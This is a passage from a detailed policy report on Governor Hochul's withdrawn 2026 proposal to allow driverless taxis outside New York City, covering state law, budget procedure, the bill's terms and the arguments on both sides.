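# New York's 2026 Proposal to Allow Driverless Taxis Outside New York City, and Its Withdrawal

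## Robotaxis and New York law before 2026

In January 2026 Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, included in her state budget a proposal for a pilot program that would have let companies run taxis with no human driver anywhere in the state except New York City. She withdrew it on 19 February, saying that stakeholders and legislators did not support it. The budget that became law in May only extended an older statute, enacted through a budget in 2017. That statute lets companies test self-driving cars with a person aboard but does not let them run driverless taxis.

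### What a robotaxi is

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle that a computer system drives on public roads, with or without a person aboard to supervise. It is driverless when no human driver or supervisor is inside. A robotaxi is a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers, who order it through a phone app.

Many ordinary cars already automate some of the driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance adjusts the steering to keep the car in its lane, but a person is still driving and has to watch the road. New York State *Senate Bill S1779* would have excluded a list of such features, including blind-spot warnings and parking assistance, from its definition of autonomous technology, unless the features alone or together let the vehicle drive without a human actively controlling or monitoring it.

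A test AV usually carries a safety operator, a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over. Waymo, the American company with the largest robotaxi service, calls these people specialists and withdraws them in stages when it enters a city. In July 2026 Waymo said that in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, after a period with specialists behind the wheel, its cars would run with nobody in the driver's seat, carrying only employees at first and then members of the public. Most people have to wait even after public rides begin. In Houston, Waymo began taking riders from a sign-up list in February and opened the app to everyone on 20 August.

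Companies can also put human operators back in driverless cars. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, after several had driven into a construction zone. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market where it sold them but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

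Remote support staff can help a driverless taxi when it runs into trouble, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). At Waymo, they typically answer a question from the car's software or suggest a way around an obstacle, while the software keeps steering and braking. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that for this reason he would call the driving only "highly automated," not autonomous. His point about marketing is fair, but for New York law it matters more that remote staff are not in the car, because the state's statute requires a person there.

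In the month Hochul withdrew her proposal, Waymo (2026), which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reported providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In September, Waymo reported in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) that it had public riders in 14 cities. By October it was also carrying passengers in Las Vegas, bringing the total to 15. All 15 cities are in the South or the West. At the end of November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles.

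In November, Sataua reported Waymo's latest ridership figure, more than half a million rides a week. That is probably low, because FutureSearch, a forecasting company, traces the figure back to late March, and the fleet's weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. Some of those miles are driven without passengers, for repositioning and tests, so FutureSearch estimates the real volume at between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. Waymo's main rivals, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, were far behind in the spring of 2026. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, Tesla ran its service only in Austin, mostly with a human monitor aboard, and Zoox ran pilots in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

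### The one-hand rule and the testing law

New York's difficulty with robotaxis starts with Section 1226 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law, *Control of steering mechanism* (New York State Senate, 2014), which requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering mechanism whenever the vehicle is moving. A driver with a physical disability may use a prosthetic device or aid instead. The section makes no exception for cars that can steer themselves, so a safety operator who sat ready to take over, but with both hands in their lap, would be breaking the law.

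A lawyer could reasonably ask whether section 1226 applies to a car with nobody in it, since no person is then operating the car in the ordinary sense. The legislature never relied on that possible exception. In 2017 it treated the section as an obstacle even to supervised tests, and lifted the rule only for them.

It did so in Part FF of chapter 55 of the laws of 2017, the testing law. The text, in LegiScan's *NY S02005*, sets section 1226 aside and lets the state's commissioner of motor vehicles approve "demonstrations and tests" of autonomous vehicle technology on public highways. These are meant only to assess how far the technology has come and to begin identifying its effects on safety, traffic control, traffic enforcement and emergency services.

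The law defined the technology broadly, as hardware and software able to perform "part or all" of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task includes everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, but not decisions such as where to go and when. A company could therefore test a car in New York that was capable of driving entirely by itself.

Testing was allowed only under certain conditions. A tester first needed approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A person with a valid license for that class of vehicle had to be in the car whenever it was on a public highway. The car had to meet federal safety standards and state inspection standards, and carry at least $5 million in financial security, in practice an insurance policy. The State Police had to directly supervise every test. Apart from the one-hand rule, the ordinary rules of the road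 still applied, as did a driver's duties after a crash.

When the program opened in May 2017, the state added conditions. The governor's announcement, in Mass Transit's *Governor Cuomo Announces Autonomous Vehicle Testing to Begin in New York State*, required companies to list each car in the application and the licensed person to sit in the driver's seat, while the statute required only that they be in the vehicle. Testers also had to reimburse the State Police for supervising them and stay out of school and construction zones, according to Engadget's *New York joins the growing list of self-driving car testbeds* (2017). None of these conditions is in Part FF, which left the manner and form of the tests to the commissioner. The state could presumably have relaxed them without a new law, but it would have needed one to allow tests without a licensed person aboard.

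Part FF was also temporary. It took effect on 1 April 2017, and the power to approve tests was due to expire a year later. The commissioner had to report to the governor and legislative leaders by 1 June 2018 on the tests' locations and effects. The legislature's first renewal moved the expiry date to 1 April 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Authorization*, it also required each application to include a law enforcement interaction plan, which tells police and other first responders how to deal with the vehicle. Later renewals extended the law to 1 April 2026.

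By the end of 2025, the arrangement was eight years old and had changed little. J. J. Keller, a company that publishes compliance advice for the transport industry, listed New York's requirements in its guide for that December, including a DMV permit, adequately trained operators, an interaction plan and proof of insurance. The guide's entry for "full operation," meaning use beyond testing, was "no." *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, published by the city's transportation department, also says that state law requires a test operator to be present and ready to take control while the technology is running. The city requires its own permit in addition to the state's.

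A company could run self-driving cars on New York's roads for years and still have no legal way to operate a robotaxi service. The DMV could approve only demonstrations and tests, and each required a licensed person "present within such vehicle," so remote staff did not qualify. New York law therefore allowed only the first stage of Waymo's sequence for entering a city.

The need for a safety operator was more of an obstacle to robotaxis than the rules on fares. Part FF does not ban charging passengers, and NYC DOT requires companies that use test AVs as for-hire vehicles (taxis and other cars that carry passengers for payment) to follow the rules of the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. Their operators must also follow those rules and hold a commission license. But a company that has to pay a safety operator in each taxi gets practice and some publicity without the labor savings that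 make a driverless fleet worth building.

Legislators had drafted bills to address this. One in the State Senate would have created a legal category called an "on-demand autonomous vehicle network," a ride-hailing company that uses an app to dispatch fully autonomous vehicles to carry passengers or goods. That definition closely matches Waymo's service. New York had enacted no similar law when Hochul presented her budget in January 2026, less than three months before the testing law was due to expire.

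### How New York makes a budget

The state's fiscal year begins on 1 April, the same date the testing law kept expiring, so renewing it became part of the budget almost by default. The governor's January budget was also the natural place to propose a larger change.

The process starts with the executive budget, the spending plan that the governor sends to the legislature each January. With it come appropriation bills, which authorize the spending, and Article VII bills, which change other state laws and are named after the article of the state constitution that governs the budget. These changes are meant to put the spending plan into effect, but some have very little to do with money.

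The 2017 bill that contained the testing law also covered many other subjects, and a legislator who wanted one measure had to vote for all of them. In LegiScan's text, the parts around Part FF require courts to translate orders of protection for people who need an interpreter, raise the permitted number of land banks (public bodies that take over foreclosed property) from 20 to 25, and secure property-tax exemptions for older residents and veterans in one village, Spring Valley. The part after Part FF deals with traffic fines.

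For 30 days after submitting the budget, the governor may amend it freely. Governors use these changes, known in Albany as the 30-day amendments, to correct drafting errors and to add or remove proposals. After the 30 days, the governor needs the legislature's consent to change the bills. A proposal the governor removes within that period will not be in the bills when negotiations start, although either house can put it back.

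In March the Senate and the Assembly each publish a one-house budget, in which they accept, rewrite or omit the governor's proposals. These budgets are opening positions with no legal force, and they show outsiders which items each house is prepared to fight over. The governor, the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the Assembly then negotiate, mostly in private, and the two houses vote on the resulting bills. The constitution normally requires a bill to be in its final form for three days before a vote, but the governor can waive the wait, so members sometimes vote on hundreds of pages within hours of seeing them. If the talks run past 1 April, as they did in 2026, the legislature passes stopgap bills to keep the state running.

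Governors put policy into the budget process because a budget has to pass, unlike an ordinary bill. A separate bill to allow robotaxis would need to get through committees in both houses, and a chair or leader who disliked it could prevent a vote. In budget negotiations, the governor can offer concessions on school aid or health spending in return for support for the proposal. The governor also has a strong bargaining position because the constitution limits how the legislature can change the governor's appropriations. It may strike out or reduce them and add separate items of its own, but it may not otherwise rewrite them. State law also withholds legislators' pay while a budget is late.

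That protection covers only appropriations. The legislature can amend an Article VII bill or drop parts of it, so a governor who puts a policy there gets only a hearing and some leverage. An earlier Article VII bill on transportation and economic development would have repealed section 1226, the one-hand rule, but the section is still in force. *TED Article VII Bill*, a memo from the Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, supported the repeal and argued that the other 49 states already allowed hands-free driving and that New York had lost ground.

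## What Hochul proposed and what became law

Hochul's 2026 proposal kept the one-hand rule but exempted robotaxis from it. She announced the plan with her State of the State address on 13 January and submitted her budget bills on 20 January, according to the New York State Assembly Ways and Means Committee's *Yellow Book* (2026), a review of the executive budget for legislators. Part E of the transportation bill, New York State Legislature's *S. 9008/A. 10008* (2026), covered autonomous vehicles in about a page and a half.

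Part E would have immediately extended the testing law by two years, to 1 April 2028. It would also have added an Article 44-D, "For-hire autonomous vehicles," to the Vehicle and Traffic Law, effective a year after the bill became law. The DMV had been able to approve tests anywhere in the state since 2017, although Newsday reported in January that the bill would let it immediately begin approving them outside New York City. Waymo already had a permit to test eight cars in Manhattan and Brooklyn, with safety operators and no passengers. The new permission was for paid service, and no company could have used it before 2027.

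The plan had little to do with the state's finances. In the state's memorandum supporting the bill, the budgetary reason for Part E is that it would let testing continue and move the state's program to its "next phase." The memorandum includes no estimate of revenue from the pilot. Even if several companies had paid the $1 million application fee, the total would have been a tiny fraction of a budget of about $260 billion.

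### The terms of Article 44-D

The memorandum described a "pilot program" for the "limited deployment" of commercial passenger vehicles. Neither phrase appears in Part E, which set no maximum number of cars, companies or miles. Any limit would have had to come from the official who ran the program.

The first change in Part E would have exempted for-hire autonomous vehicles operating under Article 44-D from the one-hand rule, which the legislature had last amended in 1971. Everyone else, including private owners of cars that could drive themselves, would still have had to keep a hand on the wheel.

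Article 44-D defined the technology more narrowly than the 2017 testing law, which covers systems that can perform "part or all" of the dynamic driving task. Under Article 44-D, a system had to be capable of "independently performing all" of it, which excluded driver-assistance features that need a person to watch the road.

The applicant would have been a "network," meaning an identified network of vehicles that use the technology to operate "independent of a driver." That phrase was the closest Part E came to stating that a taxi could run with nobody at the wheel. It did not specify who would count as the operator of an empty car or who would be responsible for a traffic offense. A network's cars had to comply with the state's traffic and vehicle safety laws, many of which are written for cars with drivers. The DMV would have had to settle such questions by regulation.

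Article 44-D barred for-hire autonomous vehicles "in a city having a population of one million or more." New York is the only such city in the state, and Part D of the same bill used the same population test for a program meant for New York City. The plan would have opened the whole state outside New York City to these vehicles, including towns, villages and the suburbs of Long Island and Westchester County. WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026) described the plan too narrowly, as opening cities of under one million people.

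The exclusion would have affected many suburban trips. To "deploy" a vehicle meant both starting and continuing its operation on public highways, so a robotaxi presumably could not have carried a passenger from Yonkers into the Bronx, or from Long Island to Kennedy Airport, which is in Queens.

The commissioner of motor vehicles would have approved the companies, as the governor's memorandum said. WGY instead named the state's transportation commissioner. Part E refers only to "the commissioner," but it would have amended the Vehicle and Traffic Law, in which that title on its own means the head of the DMV. Part C of the bill uses it the same way for the official who issues motorcycle licenses. Where the bill refers to the transportation commissioner, as in Part G on speed cameras in work zones, it gives the full title.

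A network would have needed the commissioner's authorization before carrying passengers, but it would not have had to test its cars in New York first. The application fee was $1 million, and the company would have had to apply for renewal every four years, for another $500,000. If the commissioner refused an application, the DMV would have kept a quarter of the fee, or $250,000 for a first application. Waymo, which provides half a million rides a week, could easily have afforded this. The fee would have been a much bigger obstacle for a small company hoping to run a few cars in one upstate city.

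The applicant would also have had to prove that it had at least $5 million in financial security "for the entire network." The testing law sets the same minimum for a test car. The figure, which press reports presented as a safeguard, was a weak one for a large fleet, since it came to $50,000 a car for 100 taxis and $10,000 a car for 500. The state's ordinary insurance rules for taxis would presumably also have applied, because the commissioner would have had to refuse any applicant that did not comply with state law.

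The proposal would have given communities a say by requiring a company to offer a "sufficient demonstration of support" from "municipal, county or other local stakeholders." The commissioner would have decided what was sufficient. Because of the word "or," a company could have tried to qualify with letters from a chamber of commerce and a few large employers, and a city council that objected would have had no veto.

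Part E also did not require a network to stay within the places that had backed it. The commissioner would have authorized a network rather than a service area, and could have added such a limit but did not have to. In a February memo, *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization* (2026), a group of organizations asked the legislature to tighten this part of the bill by defining support as a resolution by the local governing body, such as a town board, city council or county legislature.

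The commissioner could set further criteria, and Part E listed some possibilities, including a service's projected effects on safety, traffic control, traffic enforcement, emergency services and "the local workforce." The 2017 law had already directed the state to examine the first four, but the workforce was new. The word "may" made all of these criteria optional, so the DMV could have chosen not to consider taxi drivers' jobs.

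The commissioner would have had almost unlimited power to refuse applications. The commissioner had to reject applicants that broke state law or the DMV's own requirements, and could reject others for "any other reason." Once a service was running, the commissioner could suspend or revoke its authorization for a violation, or whenever that seemed necessary to protect traffic safety or the public, even if there had been no crash. A company that had invested in cars, depots and staff could therefore have lost its authorization at any time. Part E set no deadline for a decision and provided for no hearing or appeal, although companies can ask New York's courts to review a state agency's actions.

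Part E imposed no specific duties to report data and gave the police no role. This is odd because the testing law required State Police supervision, a report to legislative leaders and interaction plans. A company carrying the public in driverless cars would have had fewer such duties in statute than a company testing one car with a trained person in it. The commissioner could have imposed all of these duties under a clause allowing "any regulation necessary" to carry out the article, but legislators would have had to trust the DMV to do so.

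### How long the pilot would have lasted

The memorandum and the bill differ on the pilot's length. According to the memorandum, all of Part E would have expired on 1 April 2028. Article 44-D was to take effect a year after enactment, so if the budget had passed on time, companies could have offered paid service for one year, from 1 April 2027. The budget became law in late May 2026, which would have shortened the pilot to about ten months.

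Companies might have had less time than that, because the DMV might have spent the first months of the pilot writing regulations. Unlike Part D of the bill, Part E had no sentence letting officials write regulations before the program's start date.

The printed bill, however, had no expiry date for Article 44-D. The only expiry date in Part E is in the section that renews the testing law, where "this act" refers to the act of 2017. The memorandum's writer may have thought that date covered all of Part E. The renewal fee also suggests a lasting program, because a one-year pilot would have ended before any company reached a four-year renewal. When the drafters wanted a program to end, they included a date, as in Part D, which has its own repeal date of 1 April 2031.

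Courts normally follow a statute's text over a memorandum about it, so the bill as printed would have allowed robotaxis outside New York City indefinitely, subject to the commissioner's discretion. The governor and the legislature might have noticed the mismatch during negotiations and changed either the text or the memorandum to match the other.

If the proposal was for a ten-month pilot, the application fee alone would have come to $100,000 a month, on top of the cost of mapping streets and renting garages, and few companies would have seen a reason to apply. An open-ended authorization would have been worth far more to them, and it would have been a much bigger decision for the legislature than the word "pilot" suggests.

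### The withdrawal on 19 February

The legislature's joint hearing on the transportation budget was scheduled for 3 February (New York State Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Hochul dropped the pilot on 19 February, the last day for her 30-day amendments.

The amendments also added more than $2 billion in spending, including $1.5 billion to help New York City close its budget gap, according to SRC Law Offices' *Governor Hochul Releases 30-Day Budget Amendments*. Streetsblog's *Friday Headlines* treated most of the other changes as minor and the end of the robotaxi plan as the notable one.

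Explaining the withdrawal, Sean Butler, a spokesman for the governor, told reporters that after conversations with stakeholders and legislators, "it was clear that the support was not there to advance this proposal," Newsday reported. He did not identify the stakeholders or say whether driverless taxis were safe or good for the state. His wording left Hochul free to propose the same thing again.

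Part E of the amended bill, New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--A/A. 10008--A* (2026), is only eight lines long. The amendment removed the exception to the one-hand rule and all of Article 44-D, but kept the two-year extension of the testing law. It did not correct the bill's long title, which still included the phrase "allowing for-hire autonomous vehicles outside of New York City."

### From the one-house budgets to the enacted law

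Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Cut Hochul’s Car Insurance Scheme From Their Budget* (2026) reported that both houses had submitted their one-house budgets by 10 March. The Assembly's version of the transportation bill is dated 9 March. It omitted most of the governor's proposals but kept Part E, and its title, as reproduced in BillTrack50's *NY A10008* (2026), still included the phrase about for-hire vehicles. This is weak evidence that the Assembly wanted robotaxis, since Hochul's amended bill had the same phrase in its title even though its text contained no pilot. The Senate adopted its own version, S.9008-B, by resolution.

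Probably neither house tried to revive the pilot. The New York State Assembly's account of the final budget, *Overview of Assembly Budget Proposal* (2026), identifies which of the governor's proposals the legislature accepted, modified or left out. It lists the extension of the testing law as accepted and does not mention for-hire service.

A proposal that both houses rejected in March could still become law. Both houses also omitted Hochul's plan to lower car insurance rates, which Uber backed and critics said would take rights away from crash victims. Hochul kept pressing for the plan, and it was still under negotiation on 27 April, according to NYSAFP's *7th Budget Extender Bill Introduced* (2026), a notice from the state's association of family doctors. The final transportation bill limits the damages that people can claim after a crash. Hochul had given up the chance to bargain for the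 pilot in the same way when she took it out of her own bill in February.

The budget was eight weeks late. The main disputes were over climate law, car insurance and utility rates, according to My Hometown Today's *Hochul signs New York State budget, 57 days past original deadline*, and the state got through April and May on 15 stopgap bills called extenders. The final version of the transportation bill came out on 25 May, according to FastDemocracy's *A 10008* (2026).

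Hochul signed the transportation bill on 27 or 28 May. City & State's *Here’s what’s in the FY 27 New York state budget* (2026) reported that she signed three budget bills late on Wednesday 27 May, while legislators were finishing the rest. The transportation bill may have been one of the three. My Hometown Today reported that she signed the budget on Thursday 28 May.

Part E of the enacted text, New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--C/A. 10008--C* (2026), is unchanged from February. It moves the testing law's expiry year from 2026 to 2028 and takes effect immediately. Self-driving cars in New York therefore still need a licensed person aboard.

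The final version has a corrected title, but the old wording still appears in some places. The bill tracker Smith Moses' *Set 2026-27 State Budget* mistakenly lists for-hire autonomous vehicles outside the city among the things the budget allows. The New York State Assembly's *A10008 Summary* describes Part E only as an extension of existing provisions.

The 2017 testing law may have lapsed while the budget was late. It was due to expire on 1 April, as were the laws on DMV fees and online driving courses that Parts A and B of the bill renewed. Sentences added to Parts A and B after January backdate those renewals to 1 April, but Part E, on testing, has no such sentence in the final version. Money to keep the government open does not by itself renew a traffic law, so the DMV's power to approve tests continued without a break only if one of the budget extenders also renewed the testing law.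 The drafters may have left out the backdating because an extender had already renewed the law, or they may have overlooked it.

The new expiry date presumably put the law back in force from late May even if it had lapsed, since the legislature plainly meant testing to continue. But if no extender covered the eight-week gap, the one-hand rule applied to test cars again during that time.

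## The case for allowing driverless taxis upstate

No supporter of Hochul's pilot set out the whole case for it in one place, but their statements fit together into a single argument:

1. Human drivers kill and injure many people.
2. Robotaxis crash less than human drivers do.
3. Upstate cities and suburbs have thin public transport and few cabs, so people there go without trips that a robotaxi could provide.
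4. A small pilot under state supervision is the prudent way to learn how robotaxis would work in New York.
5. Refusing the pilot therefore has a cost in injuries and lost trips.

Governor Hochul's office made most of the case for driverless taxis in January, in very little detail. Her State of the State book cited "growing evidence" that autonomous vehicles can improve road safety and transportation options "when introduced thoughtfully," as quoted in Streetsblog's *Not So Fast* (2026). Waymo, a state senator and several business and disability groups made the remaining arguments.

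### Fewer crashes

Both sides of the dispute agree that human driving is dangerous. Rochester Beacon's *Should New York greenlight AVs?* (2026) reports that Jeremy Cooney, the Rochester Democrat who chairs the State Senate's Transportation Committee, cites nearly 40,000 road deaths a year nationwide and drivers looking at their phones. Newsday reported that crashes killed 2,100 people in the decade to 2023 on Long Island, which the pilot would have covered. When Governor Hochul announced the plan, Cooney said it was "about saving lives and proving the model in New York," according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Cooney Reacts to Governor Hochul's State of the State Address* (2026).

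In *Support S1012B/A539B* (2024), a letter to Hochul and legislative leaders about an earlier bill, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress explained why a computer might drive more safely than a person. It listed distraction, impairment, speeding and unfastened seat belts as the leading causes of death on American roads, and wrote that autonomous vehicles never drive "distracted, drunk, or fatigued." That is true, but software makes other mistakes, so crash counts are needed to show whether robotaxis are safer.

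The crash figures that supporters cite come mostly from Waymo. Ethan Teicher, a company spokesman, said in Route Fifty's *Across New York, debate about the inevitability of driverless cars begins* (2026) that Waymo's cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Kachwala (2026) reported that after Hochul withdrew the plan, Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, said New Yorkers deserved "the same proven protections" as people in Arizona, California and Texas.

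Teicher's figure works out to roughly 46 serious-injury crashes prevented a year by a fleet that then had about 3,000 cars, or one for every 65 cars. If robotaxis had done equally well upstate, a 100-car pilot would have prevented one or two such crashes a year. A "limited" pilot could not have prevented many by itself, so the safety case depends mostly on the larger service that might have followed.

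### Trips that people go without

Kevin Schwab is a vice president of CenterState CEO, a Syracuse-based business group that covers twelve counties. He argued in Streetsblog's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) that upstate New York lacks the city's density and that Waymo could "help fill some gaps" in its transit. Low density is also one reason buses and cabs are scarce there. A robotaxi company would face the same long, empty drives between passengers, but it wouldn't have to pay a driver for them.

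The need is greater for people who cannot drive. The American Council of the Blind of New York supported Hochul's proposal because blind people have no bus or paratransit, the door-to-door service for people with disabilities, in some places or at some hours. Its president, Rodney Stanford, asked for safe commercial use of autonomous vehicles throughout the state "as soon as possible," Rochester Beacon reported.

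Blind passengers may also fare better in robotaxis than with some human drivers. Waymo and its partner groups point out that a driverless car will not refuse a passenger with a service animal. Claire Stanley, the national council's director of advocacy, who is blind, wrote in a letter about Washington, D.C., that during a robotaxi ride she did not, for once, feel like a passenger with a "special request." Adding more cabs with human drivers would not fully solve the problem of how some drivers treat blind passengers.

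Cooney gave more everyday examples. He told Rochester Beacon that he struggles to find a driver at four in the morning when he has a flight, and that drivers stay home in rain and snow, which pushes up fares. The early flight is a good example because a driverless car can run at any hour. His point about fares is less convincing, since a robotaxi company can also charge more when demand is high and may keep its cars off the road in a bad storm.

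He also said that students riding late at night would be safer without a driver who might harass them, and would have privacy "without any sort of tracking." But the car has 29 cameras, and in July 2026 Waymo notified the police about two teenagers who were drinking and shooting toy guns in one of its vehicles, according to Central Current (2026).

Waymo presents its service as an addition to buses and trains. Aimee Privitera, its policy manager for New York, told Central Current that 60% of riders in a company survey used Waymo to get to or from public transport. This benefit would matter less in places with hardly any public transport. Newsday asked Waymo in January whether it would start on Long Island, in Westchester or in upstate cities such as Buffalo and Albany, and got no answer. The argument that driverless taxis would improve access to transport depends heavily on where Waymo starts,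 because a company looking for paying customers would have good reason to choose the denser suburbs, where gaps in public transport are probably smaller.

### Why a pilot, and why now

Mark Schroeder, the commissioner of motor vehicles, who would have run the pilot, defended it at the legislature's transportation budget hearing. He said that his department and the State Police were "comfortable" with the testing in New York City and that at some point "we need to go to the next level," according to Streetsblog's *AV Snub*. Every car in that testing had a person at the wheel, so it could show officials whether Waymo followed its permit and cooperated with them, but not how the cars would perform with nobody inside.

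That limit is a reason for a pilot. Tests with a safety operator cannot show how police would deal with an empty car at a crash scene or what people in Rochester would pay for a ride, though they can show a good deal about winter driving, which worries many people upstate. Waymo has done winter road testing in Buffalo and needs no new law to do that with someone at the wheel. How much the state would have learned from paid service is uncertain, because the bill left data reporting to Schroeder's department.

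Sean Butler, Hochul's spokesman, described the plan to Newsday as a "limited, safety-focused way to test new technology." Cooney was more concerned about delay. Uber reached New York City in 2011, but ride-hailing apps did not spread to the rest of the state until 2017, and he did not want upstate to get new technology late again. He also warned that without rules New York could end up like Texas, where, he said, Tesla had put driverless cars on the streets without permits. The comparison is weak, because a company that did this in New York would be breaking the law with or without a pilot.

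The Business Council of New York State made this point better in *S.344A (Cooney) / A.4901A (Cunningham)*, a memo supporting Cooney's own bill. The council complained that New York was one of the only major states with no "regulatory pathway" to commercial service. Without one, even excellent test results would not allow a company to start commercial service.

Business groups also expected jobs and investment. CenterState CEO's *2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026) lists approvals for autonomous vehicles among the top five of its 33 issues because of Central New York's strength in radar, sensors and microelectronics. In Land Line's *New York tees up autonomous vehicle expansion as Texas races ahead*, Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, predicted "job growth". Waymo promised work in testing, maintenance and charging. The taxis would need local cleaners and mechanics,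 but a California company would not necessarily buy its radar from Syracuse's engineering firms.

### Which premises are factual

Better data could bring the two sides closer on how many people human drivers kill, how often robotaxis crash, what bus service is like in Syracuse and how much a pilot would teach the state. These are all questions of fact, although nobody can know the answer to the last one in advance.

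Calling the pilot "prudent" is partly a value judgment. Robotaxis already carry the public in other states, and New York could wait and learn from the results at no risk to its own residents. Supporters have to believe that local experience and an earlier start are worth the chance of some local accidents. The cautious choice is different for a blind person in Rochester who has no bus at night than for a legislator who would have to answer for the first serious crash.

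The argument that refusing robotaxis does harm also rests on the moral view that injuries the state could have prevented matter as much as injuries caused by something it allowed. If robotaxis do crash much less, that view seems right to most people who add up casualties, since a drunk driver's victims are just as badly hurt when the state has done nothing new. Others hold a government more responsible for dangers it allows onto the road, particularly when the people at risk never agreed to share the street with an experiment.

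Supporters also have to decide how much drivers' livelihoods count. Butler told Newsday that Hochul had "no interest in advancing policies that put hardworking New Yorkers' jobs at risk." Taken literally, that would require the pilot to threaten no jobs, which the bill did not guarantee. Waymo answered that change would come slowly. Route Fifty compared the company's national fleet of 3,000 with the more than 130,000 for-hire vehicles licensed in New York City alone.

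This reassurance about jobs conflicts with the safety case. A small fleet would threaten few jobs but also prevent few crashes. A fleet large enough to make New York's roads noticeably safer would have to replace much human driving, some of it by people who drive for a living. Supporters can openly accept those job losses, or they can hope that robotaxis mostly replace private cars, but they cannot claim both the full safety benefit of a large fleet and the small job losses of a pilot.

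### Who funds the advocates

Much of the organized support is connected to Waymo or its sister company Google. Waymo has spent at least $2.5 million since 2019 on lobbying city and state officials, according to Route Fifty. Rochester Beacon cited a Politico figure of $1.8 million for lobbying Hochul and other state officials. Lobbyists contacted Cooney about his bill 69 times, including 50 times on Waymo's behalf.

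Cooney also sits on the advisory board of Chamber of Progress, Streetsblog reported. The group's funders include Google, Amazon, Uber, Meta and Apple, according to an editor's note on Kachwala's article. Waymo sponsors CenterState CEO's innovation hub in Syracuse, and a Waymo policy director was the featured speaker at CenterState CEO's 2025 annual meeting. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which openly represents the industry, described its members in a 2024 letter to New York's leaders as technology, ridesharing, trucking and automotive companies.

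The charity Mothers Against Drunk Driving promotes Waymo as a way to end impaired driving. Its regional director, Paige Carbone, told Route Fifty that Waymo gives it money as part of their partnership. In *Waymo Receives the ADC Testing Permit from the NYC DOT*, the national American Council of the Blind calls Waymo a partner, and Waymo lists the council in its accessibility network, but a partnership does not necessarily involve money.

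A legislator who heard from Waymo, Chamber of Progress and CenterState CEO had not heard three independent opinions. Those ties don't make the arguments wrong, because blind people need rides whoever sponsors the campaign, and companies naturally fund groups that already agree with them.

Despite this activity, supporters were nearly absent from the one public hearing on the transportation budget. The New York State Legislature's *2026 Joint Budget Hearing* (2026), the witness list for 3 February, includes none of the companies, business groups or blind people's organizations named here. They may have sent written testimony, but at the hearing Schroeder, a member of Hochul's administration, was left to defend the plan.

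### Whether to leave out New York City

Supporters disagreed about the pilot's most important limit, its exclusion of New York City. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, was content to begin elsewhere, and said shortly before the withdrawal that a service outside the city would be "an opportunity to grow more fans," according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. Waymo plainly had the city in mind too. Its policy chief, Justin Kintz, praised New York's "first-in-the-nation congestion management strategies" when he welcomed the proposal in January, according to Engadget's *Proposed legislation opens the door to robotaxi services in New York*. He presumably meant the congestion toll in Manhattan, where the pilot would not have allowed robotaxis.

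Cooney welcomed the pilot, but his own bill would cover the whole state. He has also pressed New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, an ally of the city's taxi drivers, not to block AVs there. Cooney told Politico, in a remark that Governing reprinted, that Mamdani "can't be the outlier" if other mayors permit them. The Business Council also wants the city open, on terms that suit new companies. In *S.2688 Hoylman-Sigal / A.793 Lasher*, it opposed a bill that it said would reserve robotaxi licenses in the city for owners of taxi medallions, the permits that yellow cabs need.

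Whether supporters agree with excluding New York City depends largely on why they want driverless taxis. If the main aim is to make up for sparse public transit, it makes sense to start upstate and leave out the city, which has the subway. The exclusion is harder to defend if the main aim is to prevent deaths caused by human drivers, because the city has many of them too. In that case, only caution or politics would justify starting elsewhere.

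Other supporters wanted a smaller start or firmer conditions. In May, after the withdrawal, State Senator Patricia Fahy introduced a bill to start driverless service in Albany and Rensselaer counties before expanding it statewide, WGNA reported. The American Foundation for the Blind (2026), which is also in Waymo's network, urged the council in Washington, D.C. to require AVs to be accessible to all people with disabilities, rather than rely on the companies' promises. Uber, which helps fund Chamber of Progress and offers robotaxi rides in other states, told Route Fifty that New York should slow down until it had dealt with worker protections, accessibility and congestion.

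## The case against, and the case for stricter terms

Drivers' groups, transport unions and some legislators opposed driverless taxis anywhere in New York. Street-safety and cycling groups were mostly willing to accept them upstate if the law gave local governments more say and put more duties on the companies. All of them worried about safety, but a better-drafted bill could probably have satisfied only the street-safety groups, because safety rules would not replace the fares drivers would lose to robotaxis.

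### Drivers' livelihoods

Bhairavi Desai, executive director of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told Newsday that autonomous vehicles would cost "hundreds of thousands of working-class families their primary livelihood." Her alliance represents 21,000 drivers of yellow cabs, liveries and app-dispatched cars, according to Columbia News Service's *Drivers Push Back Against Waymo's Expansion in New York* (2025). Losses that large would require robotaxis to replace drivers across New York City, which Hochul's plan excluded.

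Some drivers feared even a small pilot. Michele Dottin, who has driven for ride-hailing apps for 11 years, said drivers would suffer from "even one autonomous vehicle" (Galindo, 2026, *Rideshare drivers raise concerns over robo-taxi proposal*). One car would not visibly affect anyone's pay, but her other point is harder to answer. She said few other jobs still let an independent contractor make a decent living. Brendan Sexton, president of the Independent Drivers Guild, which represents app drivers, told Galindo that wages had fallen where robotaxis had launched, but Galindo gives no figures.

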